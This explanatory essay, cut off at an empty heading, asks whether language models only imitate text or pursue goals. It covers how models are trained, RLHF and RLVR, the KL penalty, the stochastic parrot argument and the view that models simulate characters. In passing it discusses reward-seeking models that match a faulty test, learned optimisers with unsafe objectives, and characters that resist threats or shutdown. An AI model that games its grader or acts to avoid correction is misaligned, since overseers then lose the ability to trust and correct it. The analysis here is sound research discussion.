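# Stochastic parrots and reward optimisers: whether language models only imitate human writing or pursue goals

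## How language models are trained and what optimising means

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that write programs or operate a computer with little supervision. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together pieces of human writing without meaning anything by them. Other researchers reply that developers now reward models for results, such as a correct proof or a working program, as well as training them to copy text, and that a system trained this way may come to pursue goals. The disagreement matters for assessing existential risk from AI, because the best-known arguments for that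 risk concern machines that are good at bringing about some outcome whether or not people want it.

Both sides appeal to facts about training, and both use the word "optimise", often in different senses.

### Learning to predict text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training starts from a very large body of text, much of it from the web. At each position in the text the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

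loss = −log P(actual next token | all earlier tokens)

If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and the loss is zero only if it gave a probability of 1. The training program adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that minimising the total loss is therefore the same as making the training text as probable as possible under the model.

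Suppose an opening continues with "tea" in seven texts out of ten and with "coffee" in the other three. The loss is lowest when the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 and "coffee" a probability of 0.3. Giving "tea" a probability of 1 would produce a higher loss. Truth and usefulness reduce the loss only to the extent that they help the model predict what people wrote, including their mistakes.

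Researchers call the result a base model. A program generates text from it by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating with the longer text until it draws a special token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most likely tokens. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce different texts.

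A base model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Lambert gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with "George W. Bush", then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. The Allen Institute for AI trained the same model further to make Tülu 3 405B, which replied in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his terms. Everything done to a model after the base stage is called post-training.

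Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses, format each pair with markers for the user's and assistant's turns, and train the model on them with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. The main technical change is that only the response tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce answers and not to predict questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established this approach in 2022, used about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million. This is still imitation, but no longer purely of people, since most of Tülu 3's examples came from other language models such as GPT-4o.

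### Training on scores

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from scores on its own outputs instead of from example answers. A grader gives each output a score, called the reward, and an update called the policy gradient makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. In classical RL, an agent acts over many steps in an environment that changes as it acts. In the standard setup for chatbots, as Lambert explains, the whole answer counts as one action, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote.

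In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward stands in for human taste. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number such that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice:

P(a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Once the reward model fits the comparisons, it can score new answers without human raters. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and the RL used another 31,000 prompts. But the reward model only approximates what people want, so if training optimises the score hard enough, the score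 keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. Lambert's example is the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" A few lines of code extract the final number from the response and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, unit tests run the model's code on known inputs and check the outputs. *Tulu 3* (2024), which Lambert helped to write, introduced the name RLVR and used 29,946 prompts. Half were mathematics problems and half were instructions with a constraint that code could check. The reward was 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other.

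Such a check covers only the final answer, here 77. Nobody compares the steps the model writes before it with how a person would have solved the problem. In training, the model samples several answers to each question, and its parameters are adjusted to make the correct ones more likely. This is repeated with the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. The model learns nothing from a question if its sampled answers are all right or all wrong, because the update depends on the difference between right and wrong answers. Many developers therefore keep only questions that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

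Imitation training, such as instruction tuning, uses a fixed dataset, and the model generates nothing while it learns. RL instead trains the model on its own outputs, so training can strengthen only what the model already produces at least occasionally.

RL at first used a small share of training compute. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made RLVR famous in January 2025, took 147,000 processor-hours of RL, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to train its base model. Lambert reports that the share has grown a good deal since. He also says in *Lecture 5*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies the book, that developers now mix verifiable rewards with learned ones and written marking schemes, and that the clean distinction between the two kinds of RL is mainly for teaching.

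### The KL penalty and what it does

RL on reward alone has a known failure. If one answer scores highest, the best policy is to give that answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function. In practice it shows up as repetitive, less fluent text. The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the earlier model, usually the instruction-tuned one. Training then maximises

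expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of log(new probability / old probability). It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows large when the new policy gives high probability to answers that were unlikely under the earlier model. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. The larger β is, the closer training keeps the model to its starting point, even when moving further would increase the reward.

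This objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in a few lines. Divide the objective by −β, so that the task becomes to minimise the average of log(π/π₀) − reward/β. Since reward/β is the logarithm of exp(reward/β), the two terms merge into one: log of π over π₀ × exp(reward/β). Dividing that last product by its sum over all answers, Z, turns it into a proper probability distribution. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between π and this distribution, plus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

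new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the result covers both RLHF and RLVR, because they differ only in where the reward comes from.

A base model might give three possible answers, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only C is correct, so it earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. With β = 1, the reward multiplies C's weight by exp(1), about 2.72, which makes it 0.272. The weights now add up to 1.172, and dividing by that sum gives C a probability of about 0.23. A is still the most likely answer, at 0.51. With β = 0.2, the multiplier is exp(5), about 148, and C's probability rises to about 0.94. In both cases A remains exactly twice as likely as B, because both earn the same reward.

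If the base model gives another answer, D, a probability of zero, no reward can raise it, since zero times anything is zero. Real language models give every answer some probability, however small. With β = 0.05, an answer with a prior probability of one in a billion and a reward of 1 would end up with a probability of about one third if training reached the optimum. But training learns from sampled answers, and a few thousand samples for the question will almost certainly not include that one.

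Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for revising beliefs on new evidence, with the earlier model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. On this reading, RL with a KL penalty updates the predictor, as if on evidence that the text is of a kind that scores well, rather than turning it into a maximiser. They add that maximising reward without the penalty degrades the model, while other methods of moving a model towards a target distribution work well without being RL. They conclude that RL may be the wrong framework for thinking about fine-tuning.

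How much the Bayesian reading matters depends on β and on how developers train models in practice. The same formula covers everything from a small adjustment to the rewarded answer almost completely replacing the others. *Tulu 3* trained its 8-billion-parameter model with a reward of 10 and β = 0.05, so at the optimum the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one would be multiplied by exp(200), a number with 87 digits. Training stopped far short of that optimum. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the team kept a version from before the end of the run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which takes the Bayesian reading seriously, acknowledges that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with simply stopping early. Lambert lists several reasoning models, including Magistral and Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers removed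 the penalty altogether because a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model. Developers have recently started using the penalty again in long training runs for agents, to keep training stable.

Another limit is that the formula specifies how probable each answer should be, but not how a network computes those probabilities. Much of the dispute over "optimising" is about that computation.

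### Four senses of "optimising"

*Defining optimization*, a research wiki on the theory of agents, acknowledges that no formal definition of an optimising system is generally accepted. Four meanings recur in the debate over language models, and switching between them causes much confusion.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. Its example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that would, though the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Every trained language model is a product of optimisation in this sense, a base model as much as one trained heavily with RL.

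A system is *goal-directed* if its behaviour brings about the same outcome across varied circumstances, whatever the mechanism inside. We can test for this by disturbing the system and seeing whether it still reaches that outcome. A thermostat qualifies in a small way, because it brings the room back to 70°F after someone opens a window or the sun comes in. By this definition, goal-directedness is a matter of degree, and even a marble in a bowl has a very small amount of it, since it rolls back to the bottom when someone pushes it.

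Optimising can mean searching internally among alternatives. A conventional chess program lists its legal moves, the replies to each and the replies to those, scores the resulting positions with a formula, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. A thermostat does not search, because it compares no alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search in this way, using an objective represented explicitly within them. They insist that behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system does this, because it depends on internal structure. For example, an enormous table that listed the program's move for every position would play identical chess without searching. Many researchers use a looser standard for neural networks and count any internal computation that compares possible actions or outcomes before choosing one. Under either standard,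 a system can search and still perform badly. A program that looks one move ahead with a poor scoring formula is searching, but a decent club player will beat it from almost any position.

A *reward-seeking* system chooses actions because it expects them to score well with the grader. Its choices must therefore be guided by some internal representation of the grader, or at least of what gets a high score. Reward-based training can produce a system that has no such representation. Lambert introduces RL with a thermostat that starts out switching its heater at random and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. After enough trials, it may settle on a simple rule of turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Although the points produced this rule, it refers only to temperature. If someone disconnected the point counter after training, the thermostat would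 go on heating the room as before.

The same is true of systems that do plan, as evolved animals illustrate. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes. Hubinger and colleagues observe that in plants it produced fixed responses that work without any search. In humans it produced brains that weigh up plans and pursue goals, yet few people care how common their genes become, and many decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as an evocative analogy that would not survive close scrutiny, but the human case still shows that an optimising process can create a planner whose goals differ from the criterion that shaped it.

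A reward-seeking language model behaves differently from one that simply writes correct code when the grader is wrong. Suppose RLVR has trained a model to write code that passes unit tests, and a typing error in one test gives the tenth Fibonacci number as 54 instead of 55. A model that writes correct code, whether out of habit or because correct code is its goal, returns 55 and fails the test. A reward-seeking model returns 54. All three kinds of model would have behaved alike and earned the same reward while the tests were right, so the training record cannot be used to distinguish them. Even an answer of 54 would not quite prove that a model seeks reward, since it might have learned a habit of matching whatever answer the tests expect, without considering its score.

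It is also uncertain how closely the senses of "optimising" are related. Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned about systems that pursue a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that internal search is enough to give a system coherent objectives. They call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives. If it is not necessary, a model could be dangerously goal-directed without doing anything like a chess program's search.

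Those who call language models stochastic parrots accept that the models are products of optimisation but reject the other three senses. Those who see models as simulators of characters accept that a character can be goal-directed even though the underlying model is not. Those who think reinforcement learning makes a different kind of system believe that such a system is goal-directed, usually expect it to search internally, and in many cases expect it to seek reward. Those who hold that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal can accept that the model is goal-directed and searches internally, but they deny that training on reward necessarily makes it seek reward.

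## The stochastic parrot view

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the risks of making language models ever larger. Most of the paper covers energy use, training data too large to document, and the prejudices that models absorb from that data. The passage that made the phrase famous is about a page long. It relies on an argument about meaning that Bender had published a year earlier with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. That earlier argument is the strongest version of the view.

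### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for natural language understanding), objected to colleagues who wrote that models such as Google's BERT "understand" or "comprehend" text. Form, in their terms, is the observable side of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something that is not language. People speak for a purpose, perhaps to inform someone, to ask for something or just to be sociable, and Bender and Koller call that purpose the communicative intent. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, meaning is the relation

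M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs (e, i) such that a person can use expression e to evoke intent i. To understand an expression is to recover i from e.

Dictionaries and grammars cover only the conventional meaning of an expression, which stays the same whoever is speaking. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits what they intend to communicate. The listener works out that intent from the expression, the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. For example, someone asked by a photographer to "do a Napoleon" needs more than a dictionary to work out that they should tuck a hand inside their coat.

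The "something" outside language need not be physical. Bender and Koller's examples include bank accounts, computer file systems and purely hypothetical worlds. This range becomes important once models operate computers.

Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contain expressions, but not the intents behind them or anything else outside language. They define meaning as a set of pairs, each matching an expression with an intent, and argue that a learner who sees only the expressions cannot work out which intents go with them. More text would not help, on their argument, because it only adds more expressions.

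Bender and Koller accept that language models can learn a great deal from text alone, including grammar and which words behave alike. They call this a reflection of meaning and say it is very useful in applications. They also point out that children do not learn language from form alone. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it, and English-learning infants pick up Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a live speaker but not from recordings on a screen.

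### The octopus

In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus that cannot see either island, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and after listening long enough it can predict B's replies accurately. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

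Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for suggestions. O has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and could not build the catapult. But B had often answered similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon, but O cannot help. The catapult reply seemed meaningful only because A assumed it came from a person with something to say, and A did all the interpreting.

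Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, a plea for help against a bear. One completion advised punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. They also gave it the words "Three plus five equals", and its continuations included seven, six and ten. They argued that no pure language model could solve this arithmetic problem.

That forecast was wrong. Later base models complete the sum correctly, and current chatbots give usable advice about bears. The mistake seems to be Bender and Koller's claim that O, lacking meaning, would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people keep finding new things to talk about. But a learner can also extract a general procedure from examples. A network that has learned a procedure for addition can do sums that appear nowhere in its training text, whether or not we would say it knows what numbers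 are.

They acknowledged that one result would seem to contradict their conclusion. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated pairs, and such a system could become as accurate as those trained on human translations. In that case, they answered, accurate translation would turn out not to require understanding. This reply is consistent, but anyone can repeat it for every task that a model masters, and then the argument no longer predicts what models will fail to do.

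### The passage in the 2021 paper

Bender and colleagues call text from a language model only "seemingly coherent", because the reader supplies the coherence. In conversation, each person has something to communicate and keeps track of what the other knows and believes. Readers do much the same with writers they have never met, forming a partial picture of who the writer is and what they have in common. They do this even when a machine produced the text, such as the long and orderly biography that OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote of a Russian mercenary group's leader when given a prompt about the group.

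They then deny that a language model's text has a communicative intent behind it, that it draws on a model of the world, and that it draws on a model of what the reader is thinking. They argue that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and that the machine cannot do so. They therefore describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", using probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means involving chance, as sampling does. Bender has since credited an email from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which contained the phrase "randomized parrots", as the more direct inspiration for the term.

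An obvious objection to their reason is that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. In *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the passage, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) replies that the data preserve the wording of those exchanges but not the intent behind them. Of the three denials, Salvaggio finds the one about the reader's state of mind hardest to accept, because an entire industry now calibrates these systems to an imagined reader, partly through RLHF.

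The 2021 paper anticipates some of this in a footnote. Developers could already place a model inside a larger system that steered its output towards a style or topic, a technique called controlled generation. Bender and colleagues deny that such steering amounts to communicative intent, and propose distinguishing the two by whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

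Bender and colleagues give an example of why accountability matters in practice. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's machine translation turned "good morning" in one of his Arabic posts into "attack them" in Hebrew. The readers took the fluent translation for what he had meant. This danger exists whichever theory of meaning is right, and it remains when models improve, because readers get fewer hints that something is wrong when the output is more fluent.

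### What the authors say now

Bender and Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who signed the 2021 paper "Shmargaret Shmitchell", discussed the phrase again in 2026. Bender published *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* in May and gave an interview to *IEEE Spectrum* in June. Bender now calls the phrase a description, not a hypothesis. On this account, new sentences, images or programs are not counterexamples, because they are remixes of the training data.

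The point about novelty is fair, since even the crudest statistical model, one that only counts which words follow which, produces sentences that nobody has written before. But if remixing can yield any possible output, calling the output a remix does not imply any limit on what a model can do. *Climbing towards NLU* did make predictions, about bears and sums. Someone who now treats "stochastic parrot" as pure description cannot also cite it as a reason to expect that models will fail at some task or remain harmless.

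Mitchell's post *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot* applies the phrase to language models and not to "AI systems", the larger products that contain them. Mitchell also defends the phrase as a guard against the common error of concluding that something is intelligent because it produces fluent language. The distinction between models and systems is a larger concession than it may seem, because arguments about existential risk concern whole systems, with tools, memory and permission to act, and on Mitchell's account the phrase never applied to those.

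Bender's recent writing goes further in prescribing vocabulary. In the encyclopedia-style article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and classes large language models among "synthetic media generating machines". In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend that writers describe computer systems by what people build or use them to do, attribute agency to those people, and avoid flattering metaphors about cognition.

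### Several claims under one phrase

People who call a model a stochastic parrot can be making different claims, and evidence against one often does not refute the others.

Some people use "stochastic parrot" to mean that a language model is in effect a large table of which words tend to follow which. That was true of n-gram models, which predicted each word from the preceding few. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) describes how newer networks differ, but its phrase "stitching together" fits the older technology better. The table description is wrong for current models, which compute with internal quantities learned in training and can respond sensibly to text that matches no stored sequence.

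Others mean that the competence is brittle. A model scores well on a test by exploiting accidental clues, and its score falls sharply when someone removes them. In 2020 there was good evidence for this. Bender and Koller describe a test of argument comprehension on which BERT scored remarkably well until researchers added negated versions of the questions, so that the telltale words appeared equally often with right and wrong answers. BERT's score then fell to chance. On a test of logical inference, BERT had relied on overlapping words, and it did significantly worse than chance on examples designed to defeat that shortcut. Such claims concern particular models and have to be checked again for each generation. The new mathematical results discussed later in the report are strong evidence against the claim that the strongest current models are brittle in this way.

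Some critics also argue that models do not reason, because reasoning requires a particular process, such as manipulating explicit symbols or revising beliefs. This dispute is partly about what "reasoning" means. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, but it can use new information within a conversation, and critics disagree about whether this counts as revising a belief.

The claim about accountability is of a different kind, because it concerns a system's standing among people rather than what goes on inside it. On this view, to assert something is to take part in a social practice in which speakers are accountable for what they say. A program that nobody can hold accountable is outside that practice, however capable it becomes. No benchmark result could refute this conclusion, but a change in the law might. Under the footnote in the 2021 paper, the accountable party can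 be the organisation that deploys the program, so a court that made a company liable for its chatbot's statements could change the conclusion without any change to the model.

Some people also use the phrase to say that models lack consciousness or a soul, but neither of the two papers argues this.

The remaining claims are that a model's words have no connection to anything outside language and that models have no goals of their own. Developers' use of reinforcement learning is relevant to both.

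### Whether a reward reaches outside language

Bender and Koller came close to answering this question in 2020. They imagined training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of what the programs do when they run. The model is then asked to execute a program. On their account, the meaning of a Java program is a function from inputs to outputs. They wanted to show that the request is plainly unfair, because the training text contains programs but not those functions.

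Colleagues pointed out that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which list inputs and the outputs they should produce. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably acquire the meaning of Java from such data, provided that its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret the tests. It would then have "partial grounding in addition to the form".

RLVR on programming tasks goes further, because a computer runs the code that the model writes. The reward depends on what the program does, which the GitHub text left out. Changing one character can therefore change the reward, and programs that look nothing alike earn the same reward if they compute the same results. By Bender and Koller's definition, a system trained in this way is no longer a pure language model, and they say explicitly that their argument does not cover systems trained on tasks that carry information beyond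 form.

How much the reward supplies beyond linguistic form depends on the task. A coding agent that creates a file, lists the directory and finds the file missing is dealing with a computer file system, one of Bender and Koller's examples of a world outside language. Arithmetic probably qualifies too, since they say word problems must be interpreted into "the world of arithmetic". Formal proofs are a harder case, because a proof checker establishes that each line follows from earlier ones by rules about symbols, which is a fact about form. Whether the reward supplies anything more depends on whether mathematics is about more than form, which philosophers have debated for well over a century.

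RLHF trains models on people's reactions to text. Bender and Koller suggest that a system might learn facets of meaning from records of conversations marked for success, or from signals such as eye gaze. A rater's choice between two answers is a more limited form of such data. It carries some information about how readers took the words, though raters are judging text, not conversing with someone who has thoughts to share. None of these rewards involves the physical things that words refer to, such as the coconut and the bear in Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment.

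Salvaggio replies on behalf of the parrot view that when a chatbot looks up whether a train has left, the state of the train reaches the model as more text, and the model responds by generating text. The lookup makes the chatbot more useful but changes little about meaning. The same could be said of an error message, or of a reward, which is only a number. But Bender and Koller accept that photographs paired with text could provide grounding, and photographs also reach a network as numbers. Their definition requires information that connects expressions with something else, but does not specify how that information must arrive.

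The argument that training contains only form no longer applies to models trained with substantial reinforcement learning, at least for code and arithmetic. Running a program establishes what it does, which corresponds to its conventional meaning. But running it does not give the model anything it wants to tell someone, so a defender of the stochastic parrot view can grant that a model has learned what Java means and still deny that it has communicative intent.

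### The training objective and the trained system

In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that calling a model a mere predictor confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. The journalist Kelsey Piper had argued that post-training makes models more than next-token predictors, and readers answered that such training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on prediction. Alexander's objection would hold even for a model with no post-training.

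Alexander, too, compares training with evolution, noting that someone solving an equation is not thinking about survival or reproduction. Evolution produced learning algorithms rather than specifying most of what a brain contains. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the most important of these algorithms adjusts the brain to predict its next sensory input. A child learns addition partly because it predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child still learns to add. Alexander concludes that an AI is a next-token predictor at the same level that a human is a predictor of sense data, and that at the levels where humans do something else, AIs do too.

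The essay's example from inside a model is an Anthropic team's study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network has to track how many characters the current line already contains. According to Alexander, a separate internal feature for every possible count would take up about a hundred dimensions, while a single quantity that rises with the count would be too imprecise. Training produced a compromise, a helix-shaped curve in six dimensions, which the network rotates to compare the count with the expected length of the line. Nobody designed this method, and it looks nothing like looking up which token usually follows which.

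This argument is effective against the view that a model is a table of word frequencies. It also shows a weakness in the 2021 passage, which infers that something absent from the training data is also absent from the trained system. Hubinger and colleagues used their bottle cap example to draw the same distinction between training and the trained system. The distinction also applies in the other direction, since a simple training criterion can produce an elaborate mechanism.

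Bender could reply, however, that the argument about meaning never depended on the mechanism being simple. Bender and Koller stipulated that the octopus was hyper-intelligent. Line breaks and the number of characters before them are features of form, so the helix shows only that a network can process form in a sophisticated way, which Bender and Koller never denied. The comparison with brains also ignores what each system predicts. A brain that predicts a tiger's next movement receives signals from the tiger, while a language model receives sentences that people wrote about tigers. Alexander acknowledges the difference between tokens and sense data as a separate argument and leaves it for a later essay.

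Anyone who gives this reply can keep the claim about grounding but must concede that the model might be doing any kind of computation, including comparing outcomes and selecting among them, provided that it learned to do so from form. Whether training on sequences alone can produce an internal model of what the sequences describe is partly an experimental question. Researchers have studied it with Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game.

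### Whether models have goals of their own

The most important claim for existential risk is that language models have no goals of their own. Neither paper defends this at length, but both make the similar claim that language models have no communicative intent, and their arguments suggest several ways to support the view that the models lack other goals too.

The best support for this view comes from how pretraining works. A base model learns by predicting documents that are already written, so its predictions don't affect what comes next, and it would gain nothing by trying to steer a document towards some ending. Pretraining therefore doesn't directly reward a model for causing anything, and there is little reason to expect it to produce a lasting preference about how the world should turn out. Training can have side effects, so this doesn't rule out such a preference, but it is a strong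 argument that base models are unlikely to have one.

The argument that language models have no goals because they only imitate text does not carry over to reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own output. In training for agents, an early action also changes what the model faces later. If a program fails because a file is missing, a model that finds the file and tries again scores higher than one that gives up. Training of this kind favours goal-directed behaviour, though it may do so unevenly or only within the tasks that developers chose.

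A second argument for this view is that the goals belong to people. Salvaggio describes a chatbot's text as conveying the intent of the company that built it, in response to the user's prompt. Bender and Inie want writers to reflect this in their grammar by saying that a company deployed software that deleted a customer's files, instead of saying that an "agent" "decided" to delete them. This is sensible because a company can be made to pay for the damage and software cannot. But people affected by the software still need to predict what it will do, and they can't do that just by knowing who is responsible for it.

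The warning about readers who project intentions onto text has more force. People grew attached to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, and A mistook an octopus for a friend. When a chatbot writes that it is afraid of being switched off, the sentence alone is very weak evidence that it will act to prevent this. But an experimenter can test for goal-directedness by disturbing the system, for example by moving a file or changing a password, and checking whether the program ran in the end. The result does not depend on how a reader interprets the system's sentences.

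A lack of communicative intent also does not imply a lack of goals, because a communicative intent is only one kind of goal, that of getting something across to somebody. A thermostat has nothing to communicate and still keeps a room at 70°F, and a chess program can corner an opponent's king without meaning anything by its moves. In Bender and Koller's own thought experiment, the octopus O does not know what any English word refers to, yet O is lonely, cuts the cable and impersonates B to get some company. The octopus is a fictional device and not a theory of language models, but the story is consistent, so a creature can lack meaning, in Bender and Koller's sense, and still have aims and deceive people to achieve them.

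Whether language models have goals "of their own" depends on what that phrase means. If a goal is a system's own only when nothing outside the system put it there, humans have hardly any either, because theirs come from evolution and upbringing. If a goal has to involve conscious wanting, language models may well have none, but that gives no assurance about how they will behave. The meaning that matters for safety is less demanding. In this sense, a trained model has goals of its own if it works towards outcomes that neither its developers nor its users asked for. Finding out whether models do this takes experiments, and neither *Climbing towards NLU* nor the 2021 paper contains an argument that settles it in advance.

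Even for base models, the case against goals is complicated by the text they learn to predict, which is full of people who want things. To continue a blackmailer's letter well, a model has to infer what the blackmailer wants and which threats would help get it. The continuation will serve that aim for as long as it is written in the blackmailer's voice.

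## The view that models simulate characters

The example of the blackmailer's letter leads to a position between the parrot view and the belief that models pursue goals. On this view, a network trained to predict human writing has no goals, but it can produce characters that have them. People who hold this view call the network a simulator and its characters simulacra.

### Inferring the author from the text

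Andreas (2022) explains the reasoning behind this view in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Models are trained only on text, as Bender and Koller stressed, and not on the beliefs, desires and intentions that led people to write it. But the start of a text is evidence about its author, and knowing about the author helps to predict the rest. If a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a plausible continuation depends on what else such an author would believe, even if people like that are rare in the training data.

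A good prediction therefore combines two estimates, summed over the kinds of author who might have written the text:

P(next statement | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next statement | author)

Andreas tried this out with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements by one author, with no label for the type of author. Suppose A and B are the same size and have no statements in common. If an article opens with a statement from A, no B author wrote it. Someone who believes both sets draws on A only half the time, so an A author is twice as likely to have written the article. The probability of an A author is therefore 2/3, and it rises to 32/33 after five statements from A in a row.

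Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. By the fifth token of a new article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Starting the network in the average state for A-type articles made it write A-type text 89% of the time. The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, since it will write an A-type article and then a B-type one that contradicts it. Within a single article, though, it usually behaves like an author with consistent beliefs.

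Andreas describes a similar result with real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was good or bad, and forcing that neuron to an extreme value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. The network had learned from form alone to track whether reviewers meant to praise or criticise. Bender and Koller could answer that the neuron only separates two styles of wording, and that only a person can recognise one of them as praise. That is compatible with Andreas's claim, which is only that the network's internal state influences the text in the way an author's intention would. Andreas compares this to the sense in which a robot's route planner has beliefs and goals.

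Language models made these inferences inconsistently in 2022. When a prompt said that the writer had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, GPT-3 added that she always made it for them in childhood.

### The simulator and its characters

The vocabulary of simulation comes from *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in September 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Earlier writers on AI risk had debated three designs: an agent that pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers questions. According to *Janus' Simulators*, Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that models like GPT are none of these. In one of the essay's stories, a user got a dumb answer to a question, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. Alexander explains that the first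 time, the model was completing a text that contained the question, rather than trying to answer it. The second prompt made it a text about a clever AI.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest saying that a chatbot plays a character who believes or wants something, without saying that the network does. They compare the network to an improvising actor because it does not settle on a character in advance. If a chatbot offers to think of an object while the user asks yes-or-no questions, and the user gives up and asks for the answer several times, the chatbot will sometimes name different objects, each consistent with its earlier answers, because it never chose one. Similarly, a conversation begins with many possible characters, and each new line rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could avoid this by writing the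 object down in a hidden monologue. Current reasoning models do write notes before they answer, so their characters can commit to a plan.

They also deny that the simulator has a real self behind its characters or an agenda that the characters serve, and write that "it is role-play all the way down." On their view, a user who coaxes a chatbot into making threats has shown only that the network can produce nasty characters as well as polite ones, even if the user thinks the threats expose its real self.

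People who hold this view agree with Bender that the network doesn't mean or want anything, but they make different predictions. They expect a threatened character to look for a way out, because threatened characters in human writing usually do. Someone who thinks the output is stitched together haphazardly has no particular reason to expect this.

### Post-training as the choice of a persona

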